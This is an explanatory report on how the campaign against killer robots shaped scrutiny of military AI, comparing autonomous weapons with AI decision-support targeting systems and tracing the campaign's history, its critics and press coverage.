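# How the campaign against killer robots shaped scrutiny of military AI, and why decision-support systems received less

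## Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the contest for attention

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in attacks mainly in weapons that find and strike targets on their own and in software that helps people decide what to strike. Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned the weapons. Since 2012 advocacy groups have campaigned for a treaty against "killer robots", and since 2014 diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that works by consensus. Over the same years, software that picks out and ranks targets for a human to approve spread through armed forces. Several researchers now argue that the focus on killer robots drew attention away from this software. Whether they are right depends partly on how the weapons and the software are defined, and the two are harder to separate than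 their names suggest.

### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

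Some weapons fit this definition without using AI, including landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a watching operator who can call off the attack. The ICRC worries about the drift away from those limits.

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers descriptions, predictions or recommendations to a human who decides. The systems discussed here use AI to support military targeting. They may filter and flag information, forecast where enemy troops will move, or nominate targets, and some do all of these. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares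 them with autonomous weapons.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts older software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with systems that learn patterns from large volumes of data. The older kind might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Learning makes the newer systems useful for collections of imagery and phone records too large for any staff to read through, but it also makes it hard for users to find out why a particular name or building came up. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution that the word "support" presumes that the software helps.

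### The targeting cycle

Targeting is a sequence of tasks, which military doctrines divide into phases differently. The United States and NATO use six phases. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four. The table shows where autonomous weapons and decision-support systems fit in these four.

| Phase | What people do | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
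| 1. Objectives | Commanders set the goals of the targeting effort | No role | Mostly an aspiration so far; wargaming software may shape goals indirectly |
| 2. Target development | Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack | No role | Nominate and rank targets, suggest munitions, help estimate civilian harm |
| 3. Mission execution | Forces find the target and attack it | Identify, select and strike | Track targets, compare courses of action |
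| 4. Assessment | Staff judge what the attack achieved | No role | Help assess damage and inform after-action reports |

"No role" describes the weapon in operation, but engineers and officers settle its target profile long before then. Force is used only in mission execution, though the decision to use it can take shape in any of the three phases up to that point, and in practice the phases overlap and loop back on one another. A debate confined to weapons that fire by themselves therefore covers only the end of the targeting process. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, and decision-support software has entered that part of the work.

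Armed forces also want autonomous weapons and decision-support systems for different reasons. Autonomous weapons let them operate where the enemy jams communications or where commanders will not risk their own people. Decision-support systems are meant to help them process more data than their analysts can read and make decisions faster than their opponents.

### The law that governs both

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whether an attack involves an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.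 The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and answer for them, even when machines carry out technical tasks.

Buildings are harder to classify as military objectives than tanks, which qualify by their nature. A hotel qualifies only through its location, purpose or use, for instance while troops sleep there, and only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. It stops qualifying when the troops leave. A picture of the roof will rarely show whether a hotel qualifies. In case of doubt, an object normally devoted to civilian purposes is presumed to be civilian under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

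### One building, two routes

In a hypothetical case, an enemy unit used a grain store on the edge of a town as a vehicle depot until it left three weeks ago. Displaced families now sleep in the building, and a relief organisation parks its lorries in the yard.

Suppose first that a commander launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Its target profile for a depot combines a large roof, several heavy vehicles close by and warm engines. The munition's sensors detect the grain store and the relief lorries, which match the profile, and it dives at them. The profile cannot tell a relief lorry from an army lorry, and the commander wrongly judged that nothing civilian in the area would fit it. The profile's designers, its testers or the commander might have caught this before launch. After launch, only a supervisor with a working data link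 and a few seconds to spare could have done so. In the SIPRI comparison's terms, the risk is direct because a false identification becomes an attack unless something prevents it.

A decision-support system could also assess the same grain store. The software merges satellite images, phone signals and a month-old intelligence report, finds that the building resembles known depots, and places it ninth on a list of eighty. An officer sees the high score and approves the entry. A planner picks a bomb, and a pilot drops it the next morning. This time the error entered during target development, a day before the pilot released the bomb, because the report was old and the resemblance was misleading. Blanchard and Bruun class the risk as indirect because the ranking led to harm only through the officer who believed it and the people who acted on that belief.

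The human checks that make the route through the officer look much safer help only if the people making them have time, and information that does not come from the same system. An analyst could have asked for a fresh image, a legal adviser could have asked who uses the building now, and the pilot might have noticed washing lines. An officer with eighty entries to clear before the evening may have neither the time nor the independent information. The ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* notes that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is especially pronounced under stress. It also describes how an error in one system can cascade through others that feed the same decision. If the software that estimates civilian casualties draws on the same old report, it will show a depot with no civilians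 in it, and the strike will look proportionate too.

Either mistake can recur, because a bad profile goes into every munition of the type and a bad correlation marks every similar grain store in the region. Speed makes this worse, because more attacks can follow before anyone gets better information. However, the ICRC accepts that careful use of decision-support systems can reduce civilian harm, and it suggests building tools that track civilian populations and alert forces to their presence. Such a tool, with recent images, might have found the families in the grain store whom a tired analyst missed.

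The two kinds of system also raise different legal questions. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, so the assessment may be out of date by the time of the strike. With a decision-support system, the user makes the assessment after seeing the output, and it is unsettled how far a person may rely on a machine's probability estimate in a judgement that the law assigns to humans. The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it applies less clearly to decision-support software. Accountability is difficult in both cases because many people contribute to the outcome and none of them may be able to explain the system's output.

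### Why the boundary blurs

The two routes are harder to separate in real systems than in an invented case. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires independently of the operator. The same equipment can therefore be used as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software directly to fire controls, so that a recommendation automatically cues the weapon for its user. An officer who approves everything on the list also turns the software into what the SIPRI comparison calls a de facto autonomous weapon, even though the code is unchanged.

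The phrase "human in the loop" means only that a human must approve an action before the system carries it out. The human may give that approval without thinking about it, and Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that a place in the loop does not guarantee involvement of any particular quality.

Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command, and that drawing it is a policy choice. This is compatible with Wood and colleagues' argument that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and that critics should name the exact system they mean. A system's category is less informative than what the system does and how long anyone has to stop it.

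Campaigners have their own standard, meaningful human control, under which humans must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Its exact meaning is disputed. According to a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, the idea is "intuitively appealing", but abstract concepts are of little use to armed forces if they ignore how targeting works. In the same year CNA, an American research organisation, concluded from evidence from recent battlefields that focusing narrowly on the final decision to engage would not adequately protect civilians. In the version of the grain-store case with the officer, the families die even though humans make every decision.

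### How issues win attention

Three terms from research on political communication and advocacy are useful for discussing why autonomous weapons got a campaign. Salience is an issue's prominence in the news, in public opinion or on an official agenda. Agenda-setting is the process by which people come to treat some problems, and not others, as needing action. Framing means presenting an issue so that one definition of the problem, one cause and one remedy stand out.

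Entman (1993), in *Framing*, illustrated the power of frames with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they offered a programme that would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. Entman inferred that a frame draws attention to some aspects of reality and away from others, which matters a good deal for military AI.

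The phrase "killer robot" presents the absence of a human as the central problem. People who accept that framing will tend to see the presence of a human as the remedy, and decision-support systems include a human by design. The framing could plausibly have reduced scrutiny of these systems without mentioning them, but this remains a hypothesis. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience.

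Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, argued that gatekeeper organisations strongly influence which weapons attract campaigns. These are well-connected advocacy groups whose adoption of an issue leads others to take it up. Carpenter compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had become the subject of international norms, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were neglecting. The campaign against killer robots began a year later. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, an article for World Politics Review, Carpenter later asked why campaigners had settled on a weapon that did not yet exist, even though remotely piloted drones already troubled the public.

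Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni doubts that gatekeepers have so much power. She argues that rich and well-connected groups are often less able to set agendas than earlier scholars supposed, and that competition among a wider community of professionals has more influence. This disagreement affects how much blame anyone can assign. If a few organisations decide what counts as an issue, a different choice by them might have put targeting software on the agenda years earlier. Otherwise, critics of the campaign are crediting it with influence it did not have.

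### Three claims

The complaint that killer robots crowded out everything else combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Attention concentrated on autonomous weapons.
- Decision-support systems received less oversight.
- The concentration of attention caused the lack of oversight.

The academics Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo, Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz came close to asserting all three claims in a 2025 submission to the UN. They described a "persistent focus" on autonomous weapons "at the expense of" decision-support systems. The Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, has published the submission.

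The claim about attention is the easiest to test, because one can count news stories, days of UN meetings and campaigns. Nadibaidze and colleagues judged in 2024 that the dominant focus on autonomous weapons had overshadowed uses of AI that might be more influential. Heavy coverage of targeting software over the same period, or campaigning on it by advocacy groups, would be evidence against this. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, did take up the software in its 2025 submission to the UN, naming decision support first among three pressing areas. But a turn towards the software in 2024 or 2025 is consistent with ten years of neglect before it.

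Oversight, meaning rules, reviews, tests and inquiries, is different from attention. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision-support systems, while autonomous weapons had the CCW talks and two further tracks. They left open whether states should widen the existing talks, start new ones or do neither. In *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025), the Asser Institute called the software "largely unregulated and under-scrutinised". But a decade of meetings can produce few binding rules, and decision-support systems also come under general law and broader UN work, such as the Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The claim that decision-support systems receive less oversight would be weaker if ordinary targeting procedures constrained the software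 well, or if autonomous weapons faced no tighter limits in practice.

Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. Work on killer robots may have used up the limited time and money of diplomats, reporters and funders. Alternatively, the campaign may have taught people that human control is the test of acceptable military AI, a test that decision-support systems appear to pass. If time and money were the constraint, there should be people who wanted to work on targeting software but found no funding or no place on the agenda. If the campaign reassured people, officials should have defended the software by pointing to the human who approves each target. The causal claim would be stronger under either explanation if there were evidence that someone proposed adding decision support to the Geneva talks and lost because the mandate covered only autonomous weapons.

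The campaign is a weaker explanation for the gap in scrutiny if there are signs that the gap would have opened anyway. The four academics give other reasons for the neglect, including a lack of transparency about how particular systems work and a failure to examine how armed forces use them. Secrecy can keep software out of the news even without a campaign, and so can novelty. Blanchard and Bruun trace much of the present interest in decision-support systems to reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine, which came late. If military software that never competed with a campaign for attention received just as little scrutiny, the campaign is a poor explanation. It may even have narrowed the gap by training the people who now press for rules on decision support and supplying their arguments. The submission to the UN draws openly on the debate on autonomous weapons, and Schwarz signed it as vice-chair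 of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

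## How the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots defined the problem

The campaign against killer robots grew out of warnings by a few academics, which advocacy groups mostly ignored for several years. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) begins in 2007, when Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no background in advocacy, started calling on states to negotiate a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In 2009, Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They asked Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for support, but both declined at first because the subject seemed too much like science fiction. As late as spring 2011, no advocacy group had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

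In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technologies and the law of war. In March 2012 Article 36, a small group that shares its name with the rule on weapons reviews, was the first advocacy organisation to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic published a report, *Losing Humanity*, in November 2012, and seven organisations formed a coalition that autumn. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now simply Stop Killer Robots, launched in London on 23 April 2013, and a humanoid robot gave out bumper stickers in Parliament Square.

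### Who put the issue on the agenda

Carpenter, whose research on gatekeepers had used autonomous weapons as an example of a neglected issue, thought Human Rights Watch made the difference. On the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, she wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC was "the single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. A full report costs much more than a press release, so smaller groups could infer that a large organisation meant to stay with the issue and lead a coalition. Carpenter wrote in World Politics Review that nine well-known organisations were on the steering committee within a month, and that 30 attended a conference in London just before the launch.

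Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen interpret the same events differently. They point out that Kellenberger expressed little alarm. He said that the lawfulness of such weapons would depend on their sensors and programming, and he asked his audience to consider whether the weapons might spare civilians. Human Rights Watch was also slow to act. Mary Wareham, who worked in its arms division and became the campaign's coordinator, told the researchers that an internal memo on the subject had circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". The organisation began serious work only after Article 36 called for a ban.

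One explanation for why campaigners took up autonomous weapons is that the same small circle of professionals ran one weapons campaign after another, changing employers as they went, and looked for a new subject when the last campaign wound down. Richard Moyes, for example, was already interested in a ban on autonomous weapons in 2008 but could not persuade the organisation he worked for. In 2011 he left and founded Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions. Once Article 36 had taken up killer robots, larger organisations had a reason to join early, because the first members of a coalition decide how to present the issue. Seven of the eight groups on the steering committee at the launch had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had.

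The dates support Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account of who moved first. They also support Carpenter's account of what made the campaign large, since Article 36's call in March had not produced a coalition by the summer. The evidence on motives is thinner, consisting mainly of interviews and career histories. Human Rights Watch may have acted simply because its staff were persuaded by the case.

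People who had won bans on landmines and cluster munitions took over leadership from the roboticists, and this affected what the campaign asked for. Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, which ICRAC's members were equipped to have. The new leaders knew how to campaign for a total ban on humanitarian grounds. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told the researchers. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament."

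### What the frame took in and left out

The campaign explained its position most fully in handbooks for its own members. In the opening chapter of *Campaigner's Kit* (Hunt, 2019), a collection by leading campaigners, Wareham wrote that the goal had always been a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. She described retaining meaningful human control over weapons and the use of force as the "positive way of framing this goal". She repeated the passage in the 2020 edition (Stop Killer Robots, 2020), by which time the number of states calling for a ban had risen from 28 to 30.

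According to Wareham, the name "Killer Robots" came from Jody Williams, the leader of the landmine campaign. It needs no explanation, sounds dangerous, and appealed to journalists. It also makes people picture a machine with a body. A ranked list on an intelligence officer's screen does not fit that picture, and it can lead to a death only if someone acts on it. The name therefore drew attention away from targeting software before anyone had argued about definitions.

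Carpenter wrote that before 2012 critics had tended to treat autonomous weapons and drones as one issue. *Losing Humanity* distinguished weapons with a human "in the loop" from those with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, and those with a human "out of the loop", and it concentrated on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign's kits defined the problem as weapons that act "without human intervention". This definition gave the campaign its own subject and centred it on whether a machine may make the final decision to kill. It excluded remotely piloted drones and software that proposes targets to a person, because in both cases a human makes that decision.

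The 2019 kit mentions "signature strikes" and Project Maven, but as arguments against autonomous weapons. In signature strikes, drone crews attack people because of their patterns of behaviour. Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wrote that the methods used to pick these targets had led to hundreds of civilian casualties, and warned that autonomous weapons would carry the same risks, although humans had approved those strikes. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Daan Kayser, of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, cited protests against it by Google employees as evidence that scientists were worried about autonomous weapons, although Maven was a tool for human analysts.

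A pre-emptive ban was attractive because states give up a weapon more easily before their forces depend on it. Wareham urged them to agree a treaty before military investment made the weapons "a reality". But a pre-emptive ban cannot easily cover something that armed forces already use, so air defences such as the Patriot in its auto-fire mode had to count as something different. Decision-support software already in service was equally hard to fit under such a ban.

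Finally, campaigners could cite two earlier bans as precedents. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before the weapons had come into general use, and campaigners could cite this as proof that a preventive ban was possible. In 1997, after the CCW had produced only a weak agreement on anti-personnel landmines, states banned them in a treaty negotiated outside the UN framework. Campaigners could cite that treaty as proof that a ban could work without all the major military powers. But both weapons were recognisable objects that caused recognisable injuries. The landmine campaign relied on photographs of people who had lost limbs, and the ICRC collected medical evidence on blindness. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, and neither does targeting software, since the damage from an air strike looks the same whether or not a computer recommended the target.

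### A stricter test in the same handbook

One chapter of the 2019 kit does deal with the problem of human approval. Sharkey adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines and used it to grade the ways a person and a program might share a targeting decision. The last column of the table compares his levels with the campaign's definition of what it wanted to ban.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict | Inside the proposed ban? |
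|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | No |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable only if the person has time and attention to deliberate | No |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | No |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable | Arguable |
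| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it | Unacceptable | Yes |

Sharkey based these verdicts on the difference between slow, deliberate reasoning and the fast, automatic kind that people use to ride a bicycle. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. Someone who expects to see fighters may mistake the rakes that men are loading onto a truck for rifles. Sharkey cited studies of people supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at level 3 tended to treat the computer's recommendation as correct when it was wrong. Operators at level 1 were a little slower when all went well, but they performed well when the computer was wrong. He was especially wary of ranked lists, because people tend to accept the top option.

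The officer who approved the grain store from a list of eighty was working somewhere between levels 2 and 3 on Sharkey's scale. Sharkey's chapter describes what could go wrong in that position, so the campaign's experts do not seem to have overlooked decision support. But the ban they sought covered only the bottom of the scale. Their demand for meaningful human control might have covered more, since it could also rule out level 3, but that depended on a definition that states had not agreed.

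### The critics

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with the efforts to ban landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that it had copied a strategy that did not suit its subject. This was partly criticism from within, as Sauer is a member of ICRAC. Their main point is that autonomy is a function rather than a category of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, to varying degrees, and it may be invisible from the outside, so it is difficult to draw the line between good and bad weapons that a ban requires. They also thought that the campaign relied too much on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. The claim was decisive against landmines, but better technology could make it obsolete for autonomous weapons. A reader of Carpenter's blog had raised a similar worry in 2012, predicting that this argument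 would get "mired in debates about AI limits".

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes:

- argue that letting machines decide whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machines become;
- ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a type of weapon;
- press the CCW to decide by majority vote instead of taking the issue elsewhere.

Rosert and Sauer's comparison covers two successes and one unfinished case, and they acknowledge that it cannot show which parts of a strategy matter most. It also contains another explanation for the lack of a treaty. Canada led the landmine process, and Sweden and France pushed for the ban on lasers, which the United States stopped opposing, but no comparable state had taken up autonomous weapons. Perhaps no choice of argument would have changed that. The campaign was also less rigid than the criticism implies.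 Its 2019 kit already contained the argument from dignity, and Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign had begun to adopt the idea of a positive duty. Their point about categories still holds up well, and it matters for decision support because, unlike a ban on weapons that act alone, a duty to keep humans in control could apply to a person who approves a computer's targets without thinking.

In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) argue that the campaign hurt its own cause by raising too much alarm, which they call "over-securitization". In their account, the campaign kept gaining supporters and making the threat sound worse, but neither brought a treaty closer. Science-fiction imagery, above all *The Terminator*, gave the public a distorted idea of the weapons and made it easy for opponents to dismiss the whole subject.

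Solovyeva and Hynek placed existing weapons on two scales to show how much the name "killer robots" obscured. The first scale measures how much of an attack the machine carries out by itself, and the second measures whether it follows a script or can learn and adapt. A Reaper drone steers itself at times, but a human decides when to fire. The Patriot air-defense system, the Phalanx gun that protects ships from missiles, and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, can all attack alone, but only by following a script. Solovyeva and Hynek reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for systems that can choose human targets, adapt to their surroundings and attack without a person.

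Rosert and Sauer also found that talk of killer robots had helped opponents call the Geneva talks premature, which supports this part of the argument. The claim that alarm prevented a treaty is much weaker. Wareham listed Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries that had rejected proposals for a treaty, and under the consensus rule any of them could block one, whatever the campaign called the weapons. The proposed definition is also a problem because it leaves out the Harpy, a drone that Rosert and Sauer describe as fully autonomous. Specialists' disagreement about a drone that armed forces already have suggests that the campaign's slogan was not the only source of confusion.

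Solovyeva and Hynek credit the campaign with improving its definition over time. In 2013 it described weapons that "operate on their own without human supervision". By 2021 its definition was close to the ICRC's, covering weapons whose sensors determine the exact target, time and place. Taken literally, the newer wording includes a Patriot missile system in auto-fire mode.

Chris Jenks, a law professor who had worked on drone issues for the Pentagon, argued in Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* that weapons meeting the campaign's definition already existed and that states would not retire them. His main example was the Patriot. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a British fighter for a missile and shot it down, killing both people on board. Wareham replied that the Patriot was "absolutely not" within the scope of the ban, that the ban was pre-emptive,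 and that governments would decide on the definitions.

Jenks has the stronger argument here. By the campaign's own definition, the Patriot sometimes counts as a killer robot. There are reasonable grounds for exempting it, such as that air defences stay in one place and mainly shoot at missiles, but these are reasons to regulate different uses differently, which a simple ban was meant to avoid. Jenks was less persuasive when he attributed the campaign to "post-drone angst" among groups disappointed by the debate on drones. The history that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reconstructed points instead to the end of the cluster munitions campaign. Jenks wanted attention for weapons already in use, but neither he nor the other critics made targeting software their main concern.

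### Why the campaign aimed narrowly

Campaigners had practical reasons for their choice. Carpenter explained at the time that experienced advocates use only the part of an argument most likely to persuade a particular audience. The protection of civilians was the part most likely to interest military lawyers, and it matched the mandate of Human Rights Watch, which works from human rights and humanitarian law. Including drones would have brought in a separate and bitter dispute about weapons that several governments were using every week.

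Wareham also distrusted partial bans, which she told Inverse "can end up being rabbit holes". A demand that covered level 3 on Sharkey's scale would have required states to agree on how much time, information and attention a human needs before approval counts as a real decision. Such arguments can last for years, and states that want no rules can use them to delay.

The campaign was also short of money. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that campaigns on nuclear weapons, explosive weapons and killer robots competed for the same funders and often the same people. In 2017 the organisation Article 36, which had been the first to demand a ban on killer robots, named explosive weapons and nuclear weapons as its main priorities. Wareham said that funding for the work was falling. A coalition in that position would have struggled to campaign on decision-support software as well, especially since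 armed forces disclosed very little about it.

These reasons are convincing for 2013 but less so for 2019, when the campaign was already explaining to its members why a human click is not the same as human control.

### The campaign widens its aims

In 2021 the campaign began to describe the problem more broadly. In *Digital Dehumanisation*, Jones placed killer robots at the far end of a spectrum of automation that includes facial recognition and predictive policing. On this view, each is wrong because it reduces a person to data and then acts on the result. Jones wrote that people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots" but "processed". This idea fits decision-support systems much better than the old threshold did, because software can reduce someone to a score whether or not a human then launches the attack. At that stage, however, the proposed remedy was still a treaty on weapons, including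 a ban on systems that use sensors to target people.

The war in Gaza led the campaign to apply this broader idea to targeting software. In August 2024, Stop Killer Robots (2024) told diplomats in Geneva that it was "horrified" by reports that Israel was using AI-powered decision-support systems to suggest human targets. Its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* argued, much as Blanchard and Bruun did, that such software comes close to being an autonomous weapon when human approval is nominal or when the software is linked directly to a weapon. It concluded that a treaty on autonomous weapons alone "may not be enough" and that states would need to adapt many of the same principles and extend them to other tools.

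The submission also said that the campaign had warned about automation bias for years. Sharkey's chapter supports this, but in 2019 he was giving campaigners a way to judge claims about human control. By 2025 the campaign was asking governments to act on the software itself.

Stop Killer Robots made the change official in its *Annual Report 2025*. Nicole van Rooijen, who had become executive director that January, wrote that the campaign had initially focused "solely" on autonomous weapons and that its mandate now included AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and the automation of harm by armed actors more generally. She called one new area of work the "pipeline of harm", a process that starts with collecting personal data without consent, continues with feeding the data into algorithms, and can end with an attack on the person concerned. She described autonomous weapons as "merely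 the endpoint" of this process.

Van Rooijen said the primary objective was still a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and she presented the additional work partly as a way of building pressure for it. In line with that priority, the campaign's diplomacy in 2025 focused on autonomous weapons, with delegations to the Geneva talks, consultations in New York and the UN General Assembly.

Its members went further in 2026. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on behalf of Article 36 for states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. Moyes had helped to start the demand for a ban on killer robots fourteen years earlier. In June, Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and many others signed a joint statement against AI decision support in military targeting. They warned that the human in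 the loop may become a formality, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. They also asked technology companies to stop supplying such systems and, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), to refuse contracts with agencies that violate international law.

That month Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) endorsed the campaign's call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would stop some practices in which a human approves every strike, which the original ban would not have covered. How many it would stop depends on when a recommendation becomes the "basis" of a decision, so the campaign still faces arguments about definitions. Human Rights Watch left autonomous weapons out of the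 briefing, saying it was already seeking a separate treaty on them. For the Geneva talks that August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) again asked states to start negotiating that treaty and suggested they could finish it within a year.

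## Press coverage, film and public opinion

Researchers have counted news articles about killer robots and polled people in dozens of countries about them, but have studied press coverage of targeting software much less. No known study compares coverage of autonomous weapons and decision-support systems over time, so the claim that attention concentrated on the weapons still depends largely on the impressions of people who follow the subject.

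### What the newspapers printed

The best available count covers only one side of the comparison. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and searched these for four frames, using lists of key phrases for each.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
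|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a competition between countries or firms | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| AI as the end of human work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| AI as an economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

On these figures, killer robots never dominated news about AI. The killer robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame, and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that early concerns about military AI may have become less salient.

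The share fell partly because other news about AI grew. The press was still writing about killer robots in 2020, with 96 uses of the frame against a yearly average of about 53. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, also supplied about 43 per cent of the AI articles used to calculate the share, and companies announcing products have little reason to mention weapons. The New York Times differed from the overall totals, with killer robots the most common of the four frames, at 121 uses against 105 for competition.

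The search was also imprecise. When Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles, they found six that used a frame the search had missed. The same rate across the whole collection would mean about 3,000 missed articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 the search found. The key phrases for killer robots included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "laws of war", which could also match articles about superintelligence or targeting software. The database did not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal.

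Imbrie and colleagues did notice themes closer to decision support. They listed several "proto-frames" for others to study, including AI for intelligence and surveillance, AI that speeds up decisions in war, and bias in teams of humans and machines, but did not count any of them. Counting the first two, up to the present, would do much to settle whether decision-support systems received less attention.

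Other content analyses help little because they cover AI in general. Opgenhaffen, a media researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, studied The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020 and found that articles on AI and automation were most prominent under work, art and education. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022) analysed 3,098 articles and found that coverage grew more critical over time. Even *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026), a case study of the war in Ukraine that covers 308 articles from newspapers in 19 countries, is about faked images and recordings rather than targeting.

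### The open letters and "Slaughterbots"

The peak in 2015 has at least two possible explanations. Imbrie and colleagues point to the campaign's outreach that year. Another is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published that July. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit set criteria. It explicitly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, on the grounds that humans make all the targeting decisions for them.

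In August 2017 the institute published a second letter, addressed to the CCW and signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, again including Musk. The founders warned of a third revolution in warfare and asked diplomats to find a way to prevent it, but did not specify a ban.

Articles using the killer robots frame mentioned Musk more often than any other person. AI companies made up almost a third of the organisations mentioned in those articles, and non-governmental organisations under 5 per cent. This suggests that famous technologists drew much of the coverage, although Musk was also warning about AI in general, and the search terms would have picked up some of those warnings. If technologists did draw much of the coverage, the campaign was less responsible for the prominence of killer robots than its critics tend to assume.

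In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, a salesman on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians, as well as students targeted for something they had shared online. Russell warns at the end that the component technologies already exist. According to Imbrie and colleagues, the film premiered at a side event of the Geneva talks and went viral. They think it may explain a small rise in the "killer robots" frame that year.

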